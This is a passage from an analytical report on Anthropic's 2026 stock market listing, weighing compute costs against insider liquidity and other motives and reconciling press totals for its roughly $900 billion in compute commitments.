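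Ordering too little is a less dramatic mistake, but Anthropic seems to have made it already. The company told investors that it had underestimated its needs. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits depend on the plan a customer pays for, so a chip shortage may not explain all of the difference. But customers who keep running into limits can switch to a competitor.

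Anthropic tries to steer between the two. Daniela Amodei has said that the company plans for the best outcome but avoids committing to more compute than it could productively use, according to her CEOInterviews profile. In an interview summarized in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, discussed the same problem and emphasized flexibility: if the company can move work from one kind of chip to another, it can use capacity even when the original plan for it was wrong.

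Dario Amodei's best-known remark on the subject seems at first to contradict the view that Anthropic held the biggest IPO in history to pay for computing power. In Fortune's December 2025 cover story, quoted at length in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026), he said, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". He explained that revenue appears in black on an income statement and a data center in red.

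But the remark is about which of the two should lead. Amodei wanted Anthropic to earn more than its rivals, and he didn't suggest that it could do so without a great deal of compute. He was also speaking before the company signed its largest contracts. By October it was presenting investors with plans that included investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). Amodei may have become more willing to take risks, but it seems more likely that revenue had grown so fast that he could place much bigger orders while being just as cautious. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May.

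The dilemma also suggests a better version of the compute argument. Anthropic might want a large cash reserve even if it expects revenue to cover its bills, because the reserve would let it keep paying for unused capacity until demand caught up. It could then place bigger orders without risking the company on a single forecast. The IPO money would then be for compute, although Anthropic might never spend it on a particular contract and would prefer not to have to. But even a very large reserve would fall far short in Amodei's trillion-dollar example.

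### Stated uses and real motives

A prospectus may not show whether a company went public to pay for computing power. SEC rules require every company that raises money in a US public offering to include a section on the use of proceeds, giving the main purposes of the money and the approximate amount for each. A company without a specific plan has to say so and discuss its principal reasons for the offering. In practice, many companies write that they will use the money for "general corporate purposes", which can cover chips, salaries, acquisitions and almost anything else. Adding compute and infrastructure to the list tells investors little about an AI company, because they would already expect it to spend money on both.

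Such a clause also does little to restrict the company afterwards. Managers normally keep broad discretion over the money, and the rules let a company reserve the right to change its plans if it explains what might cause the change and what it would do instead. The company does not have to keep the proceeds in a separate account, so they are mixed with customers' payments and money from earlier funding rounds. Shareholders who sue would generally have to show that the company misled them when it sold the shares, and a later change of plans is not enough to show this.

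A more basic objection is that how a company says it will use the proceeds doesn't establish why it listed. Suppose Anthropic had listed only to give its employees a market for their shares. It would still have received billions of dollars, and it would probably have spent much of the money on compute, its largest expense. Its description of the use of proceeds could have been the same. To show that compute was the motive, one would need reason to think that Anthropic would have stayed private, or raised much less, if compute had been cheap.

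The design of the offering gives this view some support. Anthropic could have listed without raising money, as Spotify did in 2018 through a direct listing, in which existing holders sell on the exchange and the company issues no new shares. Instead, under the terms that Anthropic (2026) published on 10 November, 97 percent of the shares were new, and so was every share it added later. Anthropic clearly wanted to raise a lot of money for itself, which fits a need to pay for computing power much better than a wish to help insiders sell.

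The late increase in the offering fits this view less well. The amended prospectus of 17 November still showed the original terms. Anthropic priced the larger sale the next day, and its need for computing power can't have changed overnight.

Anthropic's existing reserves raise a similar doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observed that the company had "spent very little money", having raised $141 billion and still holding $131 billion. He also put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and predicted that it would need still more.

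## The view that Anthropic had enough money and listed for other reasons

Several people who looked at Anthropic's finances in 2026 saw no shortage of cash. Mowshowitz remarked that the company had spent very little of what it raised and was profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. After the May funding round, the research firm Forrester told corporate technology buyers in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic "already has more money than it can spend". Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, compared the company to a bank that runs an AI business at a loss, because it earned more in interest ($1.1 billion in six months) than it lost on its operations.

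Anthropic could clearly pay its bills in November, but that doesn't show it could pay those due in 2028. Forrester made its remark before Anthropic published the size of its computing contracts. Kedrosky pointed out that the interest Anthropic earns on its cash will disappear as it spends the cash.

Anyone who thinks Anthropic didn't need the money also has to explain why it accepted the drawbacks of a listing. Critics told NPR that being a public company would test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Forrester expected shareholders to demand predictable growth and profits.

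### Who sold in the offering

One explanation is that insiders wanted to turn their shares into cash. Forrester thought early investors were probably planning "the biggest AI liquidity party of 2026". *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed have stakes of about $25 billion each, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Such firms invest other people's money and eventually have to return it.

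But none of them sold in the offering. The seven founders sold all 23.6 million of the existing shares included in it, worth $2.0 billion or about 2 percent of the total, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage of the final prospectus. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) calculates that Dario Amodei sold about 1.4 percent of his shares.

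The founders could almost certainly have sold more shares. Each sold 3,378,378, worth $250 million at $74, the middle of the first price range, so they seem to have chosen the dollar amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. Anthropic then added 155 million shares to the offering, and investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, but the founders kept to their original number, which suggests they were not in a hurry to cash out.

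Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, took a darker view of the sale, though he conceded that the founders' motivation is impossible to determine. His headline gets the order of events wrong. The founders sold to the underwriters at $83, a price the company and the banks had set before trading began, so they can't have been reacting to the later fall. Still, $280 million in cash is a lot of money even to someone with $19 billion in shares that they can't yet sell. The cash may well have mattered to the founders personally without being the reason for a $93.5 billion offering.

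### When everyone else can sell

Insiders could benefit from the offering without selling in it, because a listing gives them a market where they can sell later. Lock-ups, agreements that bar existing holders from selling for a set period, delay those sales. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering lock-ups longer than the customary 180 days.

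Anthropic's staggered schedule for share sales lets some people sell very early. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors and officers other than the founders, and current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, thirteen times as much as the founders sold. More shares become available in stages.

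| Date | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

By early February, insiders and early investors will have been free to sell about 1.6 billion shares, more than the public offering itself. Novaknown adds that employees could sell 10 percent of their locked-up shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the 2026 results. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders. They can last up to 365 days for the founders, who may sell 29 percent of their shares around the halfway point.

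The number of insiders who have used this freedom is unknown because ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. Officers and directors do, and by 26 November none had reported selling on the market. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offer price.

The delay is a risk for employees who have to wait to sell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in Cerebras, an AI chip company, fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs. If Anthropic's main aim had been to get cash to its employees quickly, it could have released more shares sooner. But too many employees selling at once would have pushed the price down for all of them, so a careful seller might also choose a slow release.

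Anthropic had other ways to let its staff sell shares. In 2025 it bought back shares from employees at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was planning another employee sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion. SpaceX arranged regular sales of this kind for years before it listed. By November, though, such a sale would have been harder to fund. Buying just a tenth of employees' shares would have taken about $23 billion, more than a third of what the company raised in its May round.

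Meanwhile an unofficial market was growing. In May Anthropic warned that it did not allow special-purpose vehicles, funds set up to hold shares in a single company, to buy its stock. Axios reported in *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) that many claimed to have access anyway, and doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce the ban. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that in the week before pricing, a broker was offering investors a block of up to $500 million at 3 to 5 percent above the IPO price. Some holders were evidently keen to sell. A listing would also move trading from a market that Anthropic struggled to police to a regulated one.

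### Shares as pay and as a way to buy companies

Employees can value and sell listed shares more easily than private ones, so listed shares make a job offer more attractive. Anthropic competes for researchers with Google and Meta, whose employees can usually sell their shares soon after receiving them. But Anthropic hired thousands of people while it was private, and its shares rose so fast that few recruits can have regretted being paid in them.

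Listed shares are also useful for acquisitions, because a startup's owner can look up their price before accepting them. Forrester predicted that Anthropic might go on an "acquisition spree" after the IPO, buying companies whose products it could build Claude into while shutting out other models. Forrester named no targets, and it expected Anthropic to pay with the capital it had raised. With $131 billion in the bank, Anthropic hardly needed a listing to do that. If it wanted to pay in shares, one likely reason would be to save its cash for compute.

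### The race with OpenAI and the state of the market

Press reports often described Anthropic as racing OpenAI to the stock market. The company that lists first can approach large funds before they have committed money to its rival, and it sets the terms on which investors compare the two. Anthropic listed first. By late October, Parekh was writing that OpenAI was expected to list in 2027.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* advised readers in June not to make too much of whether Anthropic or OpenAI went first. Wall Street already knew both companies well, and Axios thought OpenAI would probably have published its own prospectus by the time Anthropic set a price. OpenAI's delay has since weakened that argument, but it also left Anthropic under less pressure to hurry. Anthropic could have waited for a calmer market after the November elections and still been first.

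The market had looked much better in the summer. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* described Anthropic as "slipstreaming SpaceX", whose record offering was due later in June. That offering would test whether investors could absorb a sale of that size, as well as new rules on when stock indexes add recently listed companies. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever joins it, so a large new company can count on some buyers soon after its debut. Novaknown expected the index provider MSCI to add Anthropic's shares at the close of trading on 30 November.

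Anthropic (2026) said in its June notice that the offering would depend on market conditions, which had worsened by November. Technology stocks fell after the midterm elections, and major US indexes were at seven-month lows on the day of the debut. A company listing only because the market was good would have had reason to wait. Anthropic's decision to go ahead suggests that it had another reason to list, or perhaps just that a process involving 22 banks is hard to stop. General market conditions may also have mattered less than usual. Axios had called Anthropic one of the few companies able to go public "in any market at any time", and the size of the order book supported that view.

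### Large customers

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and a bank or drug company that builds its systems around Claude wants to know that the supplier will still exist in five years. Audited public accounts and a large cash reserve both help reassure such customers. Three of the eleven chapters in Anthropic's roadshow video were about customers: the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consulting firm Accenture and the insurer AIG. But those chapters were meant to impress investors, so they are weak evidence that the company listed to impress customers.

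Customers don't seem to have minded that Anthropic was private. By the third quarter, more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000 each over the previous twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. A listing could put some off. Forrester warned its clients that investors would push Anthropic to charge what its services really cost, and advised them to avoid long contracts and consider using several companies' models.

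### Shares promised to charity

Many of Anthropic's shareholders have promised to give away much of their stock. About half the staff take part in a donation program, according to Canelakes. The company matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion more at $95 a share. The company contributes non-voting stock rather than cash, but Dina reports a $2 billion charge for the program in the third quarter.

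The founders have also said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are not binding. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half from a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 offer price. On that baseline, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

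Charities can't pay salaries or buy medicines with shares they can't sell, and no private buyer was likely to take tens of billions of dollars' worth. The pledges therefore gave Anthropic's staff and founders an unusual reason to want a public market, and a more sympathetic one than personal enrichment, since some people will be selling in order to donate.

Still, people can give away private shares too. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit last year. The listing hasn't produced a rush of donations either, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October, more than four months after it submitted its draft prospectus,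 so the fund looks more like a result of the decision to go public than a reason for it.

### Would Anthropic have listed if compute were cheap?

These motives are compatible with one another and with a need for compute. A finance chief may want a bigger reserve, an engineer may want to buy a house, and a venture fund may want to pay back its investors, and all of them will support the same listing. Some of the motives are also connected to compute. Paying staff in shares saves cash for chips, and reaching investors before OpenAI matters largely because both companies want the money for compute.

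A better way to weigh compute against the other reasons for listing is to ask whether Anthropic would have gone public in 2026 if its compute bill had been small. The fair comparison is a world in which compute costs, say, a tenth as much and Anthropic has the same models, customers and staff. Imagining that Anthropic simply bought less compute would not help, because it would then have had weaker models, fewer customers and much less valuable shares.

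If compute were cheap, Anthropic would keep far more of its revenue, which was about $17 billion in the third quarter. Its rivals would have cheap compute too, and competition would probably lower prices, but Anthropic would still have needed much less than the $141 billion it raised from private investors. Its employees and early backers would therefore own more of the company and be at least as eager to sell. Profitable companies do list so that shareholders can sell. When Facebook went public in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg told investors it was doing so for the employees and investors to whom it had given shares.

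So Anthropic would probably have listed at some point even with a small compute bill, but it is much less certain that it would have done so in 2026. With large profits, it could have kept buying back shares from its staff, as SpaceX's example suggests, and put off public shareholders' scrutiny. The wish to list before OpenAI would have been a reason to go sooner, but OpenAI would also have had less need to list.

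If Anthropic had already had enough money, it would almost certainly have sold few new shares or none. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company intends to use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure. Of the other motives, only taking advantage of a favorable market can explain raising so much, since investors were offering to invest at about four times February's valuation.

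## The view that the listing passes the risk of over-ordering to public shareholders

Some critics of the listing care more about who will lose money if Anthropic has ordered too much compute than about why it wanted the money. Sebastian Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, described the underlying problem in Fortune on the day the prospectus came out. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay for what they use. Much of its revenue isn't backed by long-term commitments, and customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic's contracts with its cloud suppliers run for years, and it owes much of the money however little its customers use.

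At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to deliver. According to the prospectus, Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, about 44 times as much. This comparison overstates the gap, because the $10.8 billion excludes what customers will probably buy without having committed to it. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, described Anthropic's revenue in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic is trying to make more of it contractual by offering discounts to customers who accept a fixed minimum over several years.

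Cheaper models give customers a reason to leave. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to them "existential". But Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, whose fund holds a stake in OpenAI, doubted that any one lab had enough compute to serve everyone who might want to switch to it, as quoted in Gerut's *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (2026). While compute is this scarce, Anthropic is more likely to lose business slowly, or cut its prices to keep it, than to lose all its customers at once. The prospectus warns about price cuts.

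### Who makes the case, and what they claim

Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, asked who carries the risk if Anthropic's spending runs ahead of its revenue. "After this listing, the answer is the public," Green (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's $2tn IPO asks the public to carry the risk*. He objects partly to the terms, under which public shareholders put in money but get no dividend for the foreseeable future and no control, since the founders keep a majority of the votes.

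Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, argued that workers, small investors and retirees would be "left holding the bag". Scherer counted at least $582 billion of non-cancelable commitments to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, and called them effectively debts. A week later, Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, put Anthropic's total obligations at more than 25 times its annual revenue. That is about right for revenue over the previous twelve months, but the ratio is closer to 13 if third-quarter revenue is annualized, and the payments stretch into the 2030s.

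Green and Scherer describe the listing's effect, and neither argues that Anthropic went public to unload the risk. Blakeley (2026) comes closer in *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us*, charging that the founders and bankers are sure to make money while everyone else bears the risk, but that is still a claim about who gains from the listing.

Showing that Anthropic listed for this reason would require evidence that its leaders expected a glut of computing power and wanted to reduce their exposure before it came. Their behavior suggests the opposite, since the founders kept nearly all their shares and the company was still adding to its Google contract in the weeks before the offering. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that the company was considering reserving up to a fifth of the offering for individuals, whose money a PitchBook analyst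 described as "less sensitive to price". This is probably the best evidence for such a motive, but orders far exceeded the shares available, so Anthropic had little need to seek out buyers who cared less about price.

Anthropic also warned investors about the risks. Parekh counted 94 pages of risk factors in its 335-page prospectus. In passages that Herrera and Kahn quote, Anthropic said that it had to expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expected growth to slow. Scherer's request was unusual because the SEC checks whether a company has disclosed its risks, not whether its shares are a good investment. But disclosure mainly helps people who choose which shares to buy, and savers in index funds may never have heard of the prospectus.

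### What happens if revenue stalls

Dario Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half the compute for training and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. That leaves a profit of $50 billion, ignoring salaries and other costs. The lab orders the compute in advance, so it still owes $100 billion if revenue falls short. It only breaks even if revenue is a third below the forecast, and it loses $25 billion if revenue is half the forecast.

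We can repeat the exercise more roughly with Anthropic's real figures. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, reported that about half of the company's roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due before the end of 2030, and that it should have around $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the IPO. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, about $67 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $275 billion by the end of 2030 and owe $450 billion. Covering the $175 billion difference would use up most of its cash, even before paying salaries.

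A complete stall is a harsh assumption. Revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters, and Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. But the example shows how over-ordering would hurt new shareholders. Their money would go to suppliers for capacity that brought in too little revenue. If the cash ran out, Anthropic would have to sell more shares, probably at a much lower price, and each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company.

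However, shareholders aren't liable for the company's bills, so they can't lose more than they paid. Buyers in the public offering paid $93.5 billion, about a tenth of what Anthropic has committed to spend. If Anthropic stopped paying altogether, its suppliers and their lenders would face much of the remaining loss. Epoch AI found that Broadcom has conditionally promised to support much of the chip financing in that event, alongside Google's promise on the Fluidstack rent. The lenders would bear whatever those promises didn't cover.

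Amazon would suffer both as a supplier and as an investor. It reported $62.6 billion of net income in the second quarter, and Gerut notes that $53.4 billion of pretax income came mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Anyone with a pension in a broad US index fund already owned some Amazon, Google and Broadcom stock, so the public carried part of this risk before Anthropic listed.

The smaller cloud companies have less room for error. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding about 15 percent when Anthropic listed, according to Patience, because investors wanted a lot of compensation for the risk of not being repaid. A supplier's problems can also reduce what Anthropic owes. Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, another small cloud company, because Lambda missed a deadline for a lease.

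The public offering covered only about 6 percent of the company, so existing holders would still bear more than nine-tenths of any fall in its value. This is the best argument against the view that Anthropic has passed its risk to the public, but it doesn't account for the price each group paid. Public buyers supplied about a third of all the money Anthropic has raised in return for that 6 percent. They lose money if the shares fall at all below the $83 offer price, while the shares could fall by more than half before February's investors lost any of their original money. The public's share of the risk will also grow as insiders become free to sell.

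### The telecoms glut of 2000

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that it was only doubling each year. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each fiber. Much of the new cable lay unused, and prices collapsed.

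Global Crossing, which built a worldwide network, went public in August 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. Its shareholders lost everything. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized company for $250 million, so the lenders lost most of their money too.

Anthropic faces some of the same dangers. It has to order capacity based on a forecast, and better engineering could reduce the number of chips each answer needs. Prices could also collapse if customers come to see rival companies' AI models as similar. Scherer thinks the leading models are already "largely indistinguishable", though Amodei told Patel that they differ more than cloud services do.

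But Anthropic mostly rents its computing power, whereas Global Crossing borrowed to build a network it owned. The companies that borrow to build data centers for Anthropic are much more like Global Crossing. Anthropic also has a large cash reserve and more demand than it can serve, while much of the fiber never had any traffic to carry.

The comparison understates the risk for AI in one respect. Fiber lasts for decades, so whoever bought a bankrupt network cheaply could still use it when traffic caught up. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones come out, so a chip that sits idle from 2028 to 2030 may never earn back its cost.

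### If governments or labs slow AI down

Demand could also fall short of expectations if AI companies deliberately slowed development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that, days after submitting its draft prospectus in June, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed. Anthropic took a similar position in the published prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but other measures to slow development had to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as saying that the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones.

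A month later, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend) and that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

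Anthropic's suppliers still expect to be paid during those weeks, and six weeks' worth of the $70 billion due in the year after the listing is about $8 billion. The delay should cost much less than that, because pretraining uses only part of the capacity and Anthropic can probably use many of the same chips to serve customers who keep running into limits. Investors didn't seem worried, as the shares were up about 7 percent soon after the market opened and ended the day even higher.

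A longer slowdown required by law would be more expensive. If it restricted only training, Anthropic could still sell access to its existing models, and its rivals would face the same rules. But the better models it was counting on for new revenue would be late, and it would still have to pay for its data centers on schedule. Revenue could then fall short of the forecast, as it does when growth is slower in Amodei's trillion-dollar example. Restrictions on releasing or using models would hurt Anthropic sooner, because they would reduce revenue directly.

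The bills could also make Anthropic less willing to slow down. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether Anthropic would keep the power to pause a release after missing a revenue target. The November delay is encouraging, but Anthropic had just raised more than $117 billion and its shares were rising. Holding back a model would be much harder if the company needed its revenue to pay suppliers.

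### Using or selling spare capacity

Anthropic could use spare chips for research. In Amodei's example, weak demand leaves more compute for training, so the lab makes a loss but gets a stronger model. That helps only if the stronger model later brings in more revenue, and Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers in the meantime. Amodei also told Patel that each extra dollar of research compute achieves less once a lab is spending tens of billions.

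Selling the capacity would bring in cash, and SpaceX has shown that an AI developer can do it. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes the company using its compute for its Grok models while renting some of it to others. Anthropic was a good customer because it was short of compute, and it initially agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access. If Anthropic lost business to its rivals, those rivals would need more compute and might rent it from Anthropic, provided its contracts allowed that. If demand for AI fell everywhere, several labs would try to rent out chips at the same time, and the price would drop just when Anthropic needed the money.

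Anthropic says it orders cautiously enough to avoid this risk. According to The Decoder, Amodei said the company wanted to be able to pay for its compute even in a "10th percentile" scenario, where only one outcome in ten would be worse. He said this before Anthropic signed its largest contracts. Even if Anthropic still meets that standard, a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome is a serious risk for someone whose savings are in the stock.

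So far, Anthropic has ordered too little computing power. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) was already reporting outages for paying customers. This shortage makes the critics' fears of over-ordering less plausible for the next year or so. But Anthropic has responded by ordering far more, and much of that capacity won't arrive until 2027 or later.

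## How much is owed, and when

Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had signed contracts to pay $900.9 billion by 2045, most of it for computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites the 10 November amendment to the prospectus for this figure. About 8 percent of the money is due in the first year, and Anthropic may never have to pay some of the rest.

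### How a future bill appears in the accounts

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy a set amount in the future. Under US accounting rules, a company generally keeps it off the balance sheet because the supplier hasn't delivered anything for it to pay for yet. The company instead lists the amounts in the notes to its accounts and records each month's service as an expense as the supplier delivers it. Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum with Microsoft, for example, added nothing to its costs in the third quarter of 2026 because the contract period hadn't begun.

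Leases work differently once they start. When the owner hands over the building or the chips, the tenant records a liability for the remaining rent and an asset for the right to use the property. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes. The liability is smaller than the total rent because money due later is worth less today. A company that leases chips for $10 billion a year for five years has committed to pay $50 billion, but at 9 percent interest it would record a liability of about $39 billion. The other $11 billion is in effect interest, which becomes an expense over the life of the lease.

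Global Data Center Hub found that, by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun and would start between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic's balance sheet will therefore show much larger liabilities in two years, even if it signs no more leases.

Some of the contracts are also take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters article on KSL, quotes a confidential draft of the company's prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic's contract with Amazon has similar terms and commits it to spending at least $110 billion by April 2036. If it had used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by then, it would owe another $20 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions, and get no computing power for it.

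These sums are commitments to future spending, not money already spent or debt in the ordinary sense. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic, according to Zinner, and those are debt because Amazon has already handed over the money. Under the cloud contract, Amazon has to supply the capacity first. Scherer, who wanted the SEC to block the listing, called such commitments effectively debts. That is a fair description of a take-or-pay minimum after the supplier has built the capacity, since Anthropic must pay the minimum even if it uses less, but it is much less fair for a data center that nobody has yet built or financed.

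### Why the press totals differ

Six totals for Anthropic's commitments circulated between September and November, all based on versions of the same prospectus. Anthropic left the figure blank in the first public version, so journalists calculated their own totals in October. A week later, Anthropic gave the figure as $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

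| Total | Version of the filing | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported on 29 September | Six large partners, with SpaceX at its maximum | Smaller cloud companies and data-center landlords |
| $542–567 billion | First public version, 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion estimated for Google-designed chips (TPUs) | Older contracts, and probably some newer ones |
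| $637 billion | First public version, 26 October | Seven providers: $431 billion of minimums and rent, $206 billion of maximums and payments due on delivery | Other providers; chip purchases without a fixed amount |
| About $800 billion | First public version, 26 October | Probably purchase commitments, leases and later agreements added together | The TPU estimate |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including contracts signed after 30 September | $150–175 billion of estimated payments |
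| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same categories, updated | Presumably the same estimates |

The $518 billion is roughly the sum of the amounts that Reuters listed. Google's minimum was $111.1 billion in the draft, Amazon's was $110 billion and Microsoft's was $31.4 billion. The Broadcom equipment leases came to $161.2 billion. SpaceX could receive up to $84.5 billion, and Anthropic expected capacity from AMD to cost more than $20 billion. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases make up 80 percent of the total, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

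Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the TPU estimate to $417 billion of contracts with various providers. Forlini's article dates those contracts to 31 December 2025, but this must be a mistake, because Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's purchase commitments on that date at $54.6 billion and its leases that had not yet begun at about $50.2 billion. Anthropic more likely signed the $417 billion of contracts after the end of the year and described them in a note to its 2025 accounts.

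The $637 billion figure comes from The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, which is credited to "AI-assisted editorial staff" and so needs checking. Of that total, $431 billion looks sound, because the October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus the Broadcom leases from the draft, add up to almost exactly that amount. Anthropic might never pay the other $206 billion in full, so the total is neither a minimum nor a forecast.

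Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion probably came from adding three amounts in the October filing. Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June, and it later added about $245 billion of minimum obligations, for a total of $832 billion. Global Data Center Hub warned against adding these amounts because they overlap, but the result was fairly close to the total that Anthropic published a week later.

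Some of the differences reflect real growth. Between the draft that Reuters saw and the 2 November amendment, the amounts for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX rose by about $60 billion. The total then grew by another $5.5 billion in eight days. At the end of 2025, the purchase commitments and leases together came to at most about $105 billion. Anthropic therefore took on nearly nine-tenths of the current total in 2026, and added the $245 billion after submitting its draft prospectus to the SEC.

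Even the largest total leaves out capacity that Anthropic expects to buy but has not agreed a fixed amount for. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts these estimated payments at $150 billion to $175 billion. The TPU purchases account for $125 billion to $150 billion of that, and the AMD deal may account for the rest. Adding these estimates would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

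### The payment calendar

Anthropic said in the 10 November amendment that it expected to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It expected $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

The $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion. EconoTimes describes it as everything Anthropic will incur before 31 December 2030, without excluding the first year, and assigns the rest of the $900.9 billion to 2031 and after. Radar Digital describes the slightly lower figures from the previous amendment in the same way. Adding the two amounts would therefore count the first year twice. Subtracting the smaller from the larger shows how much of the $451.6 billion falls after the first year.

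| Period | Amount | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

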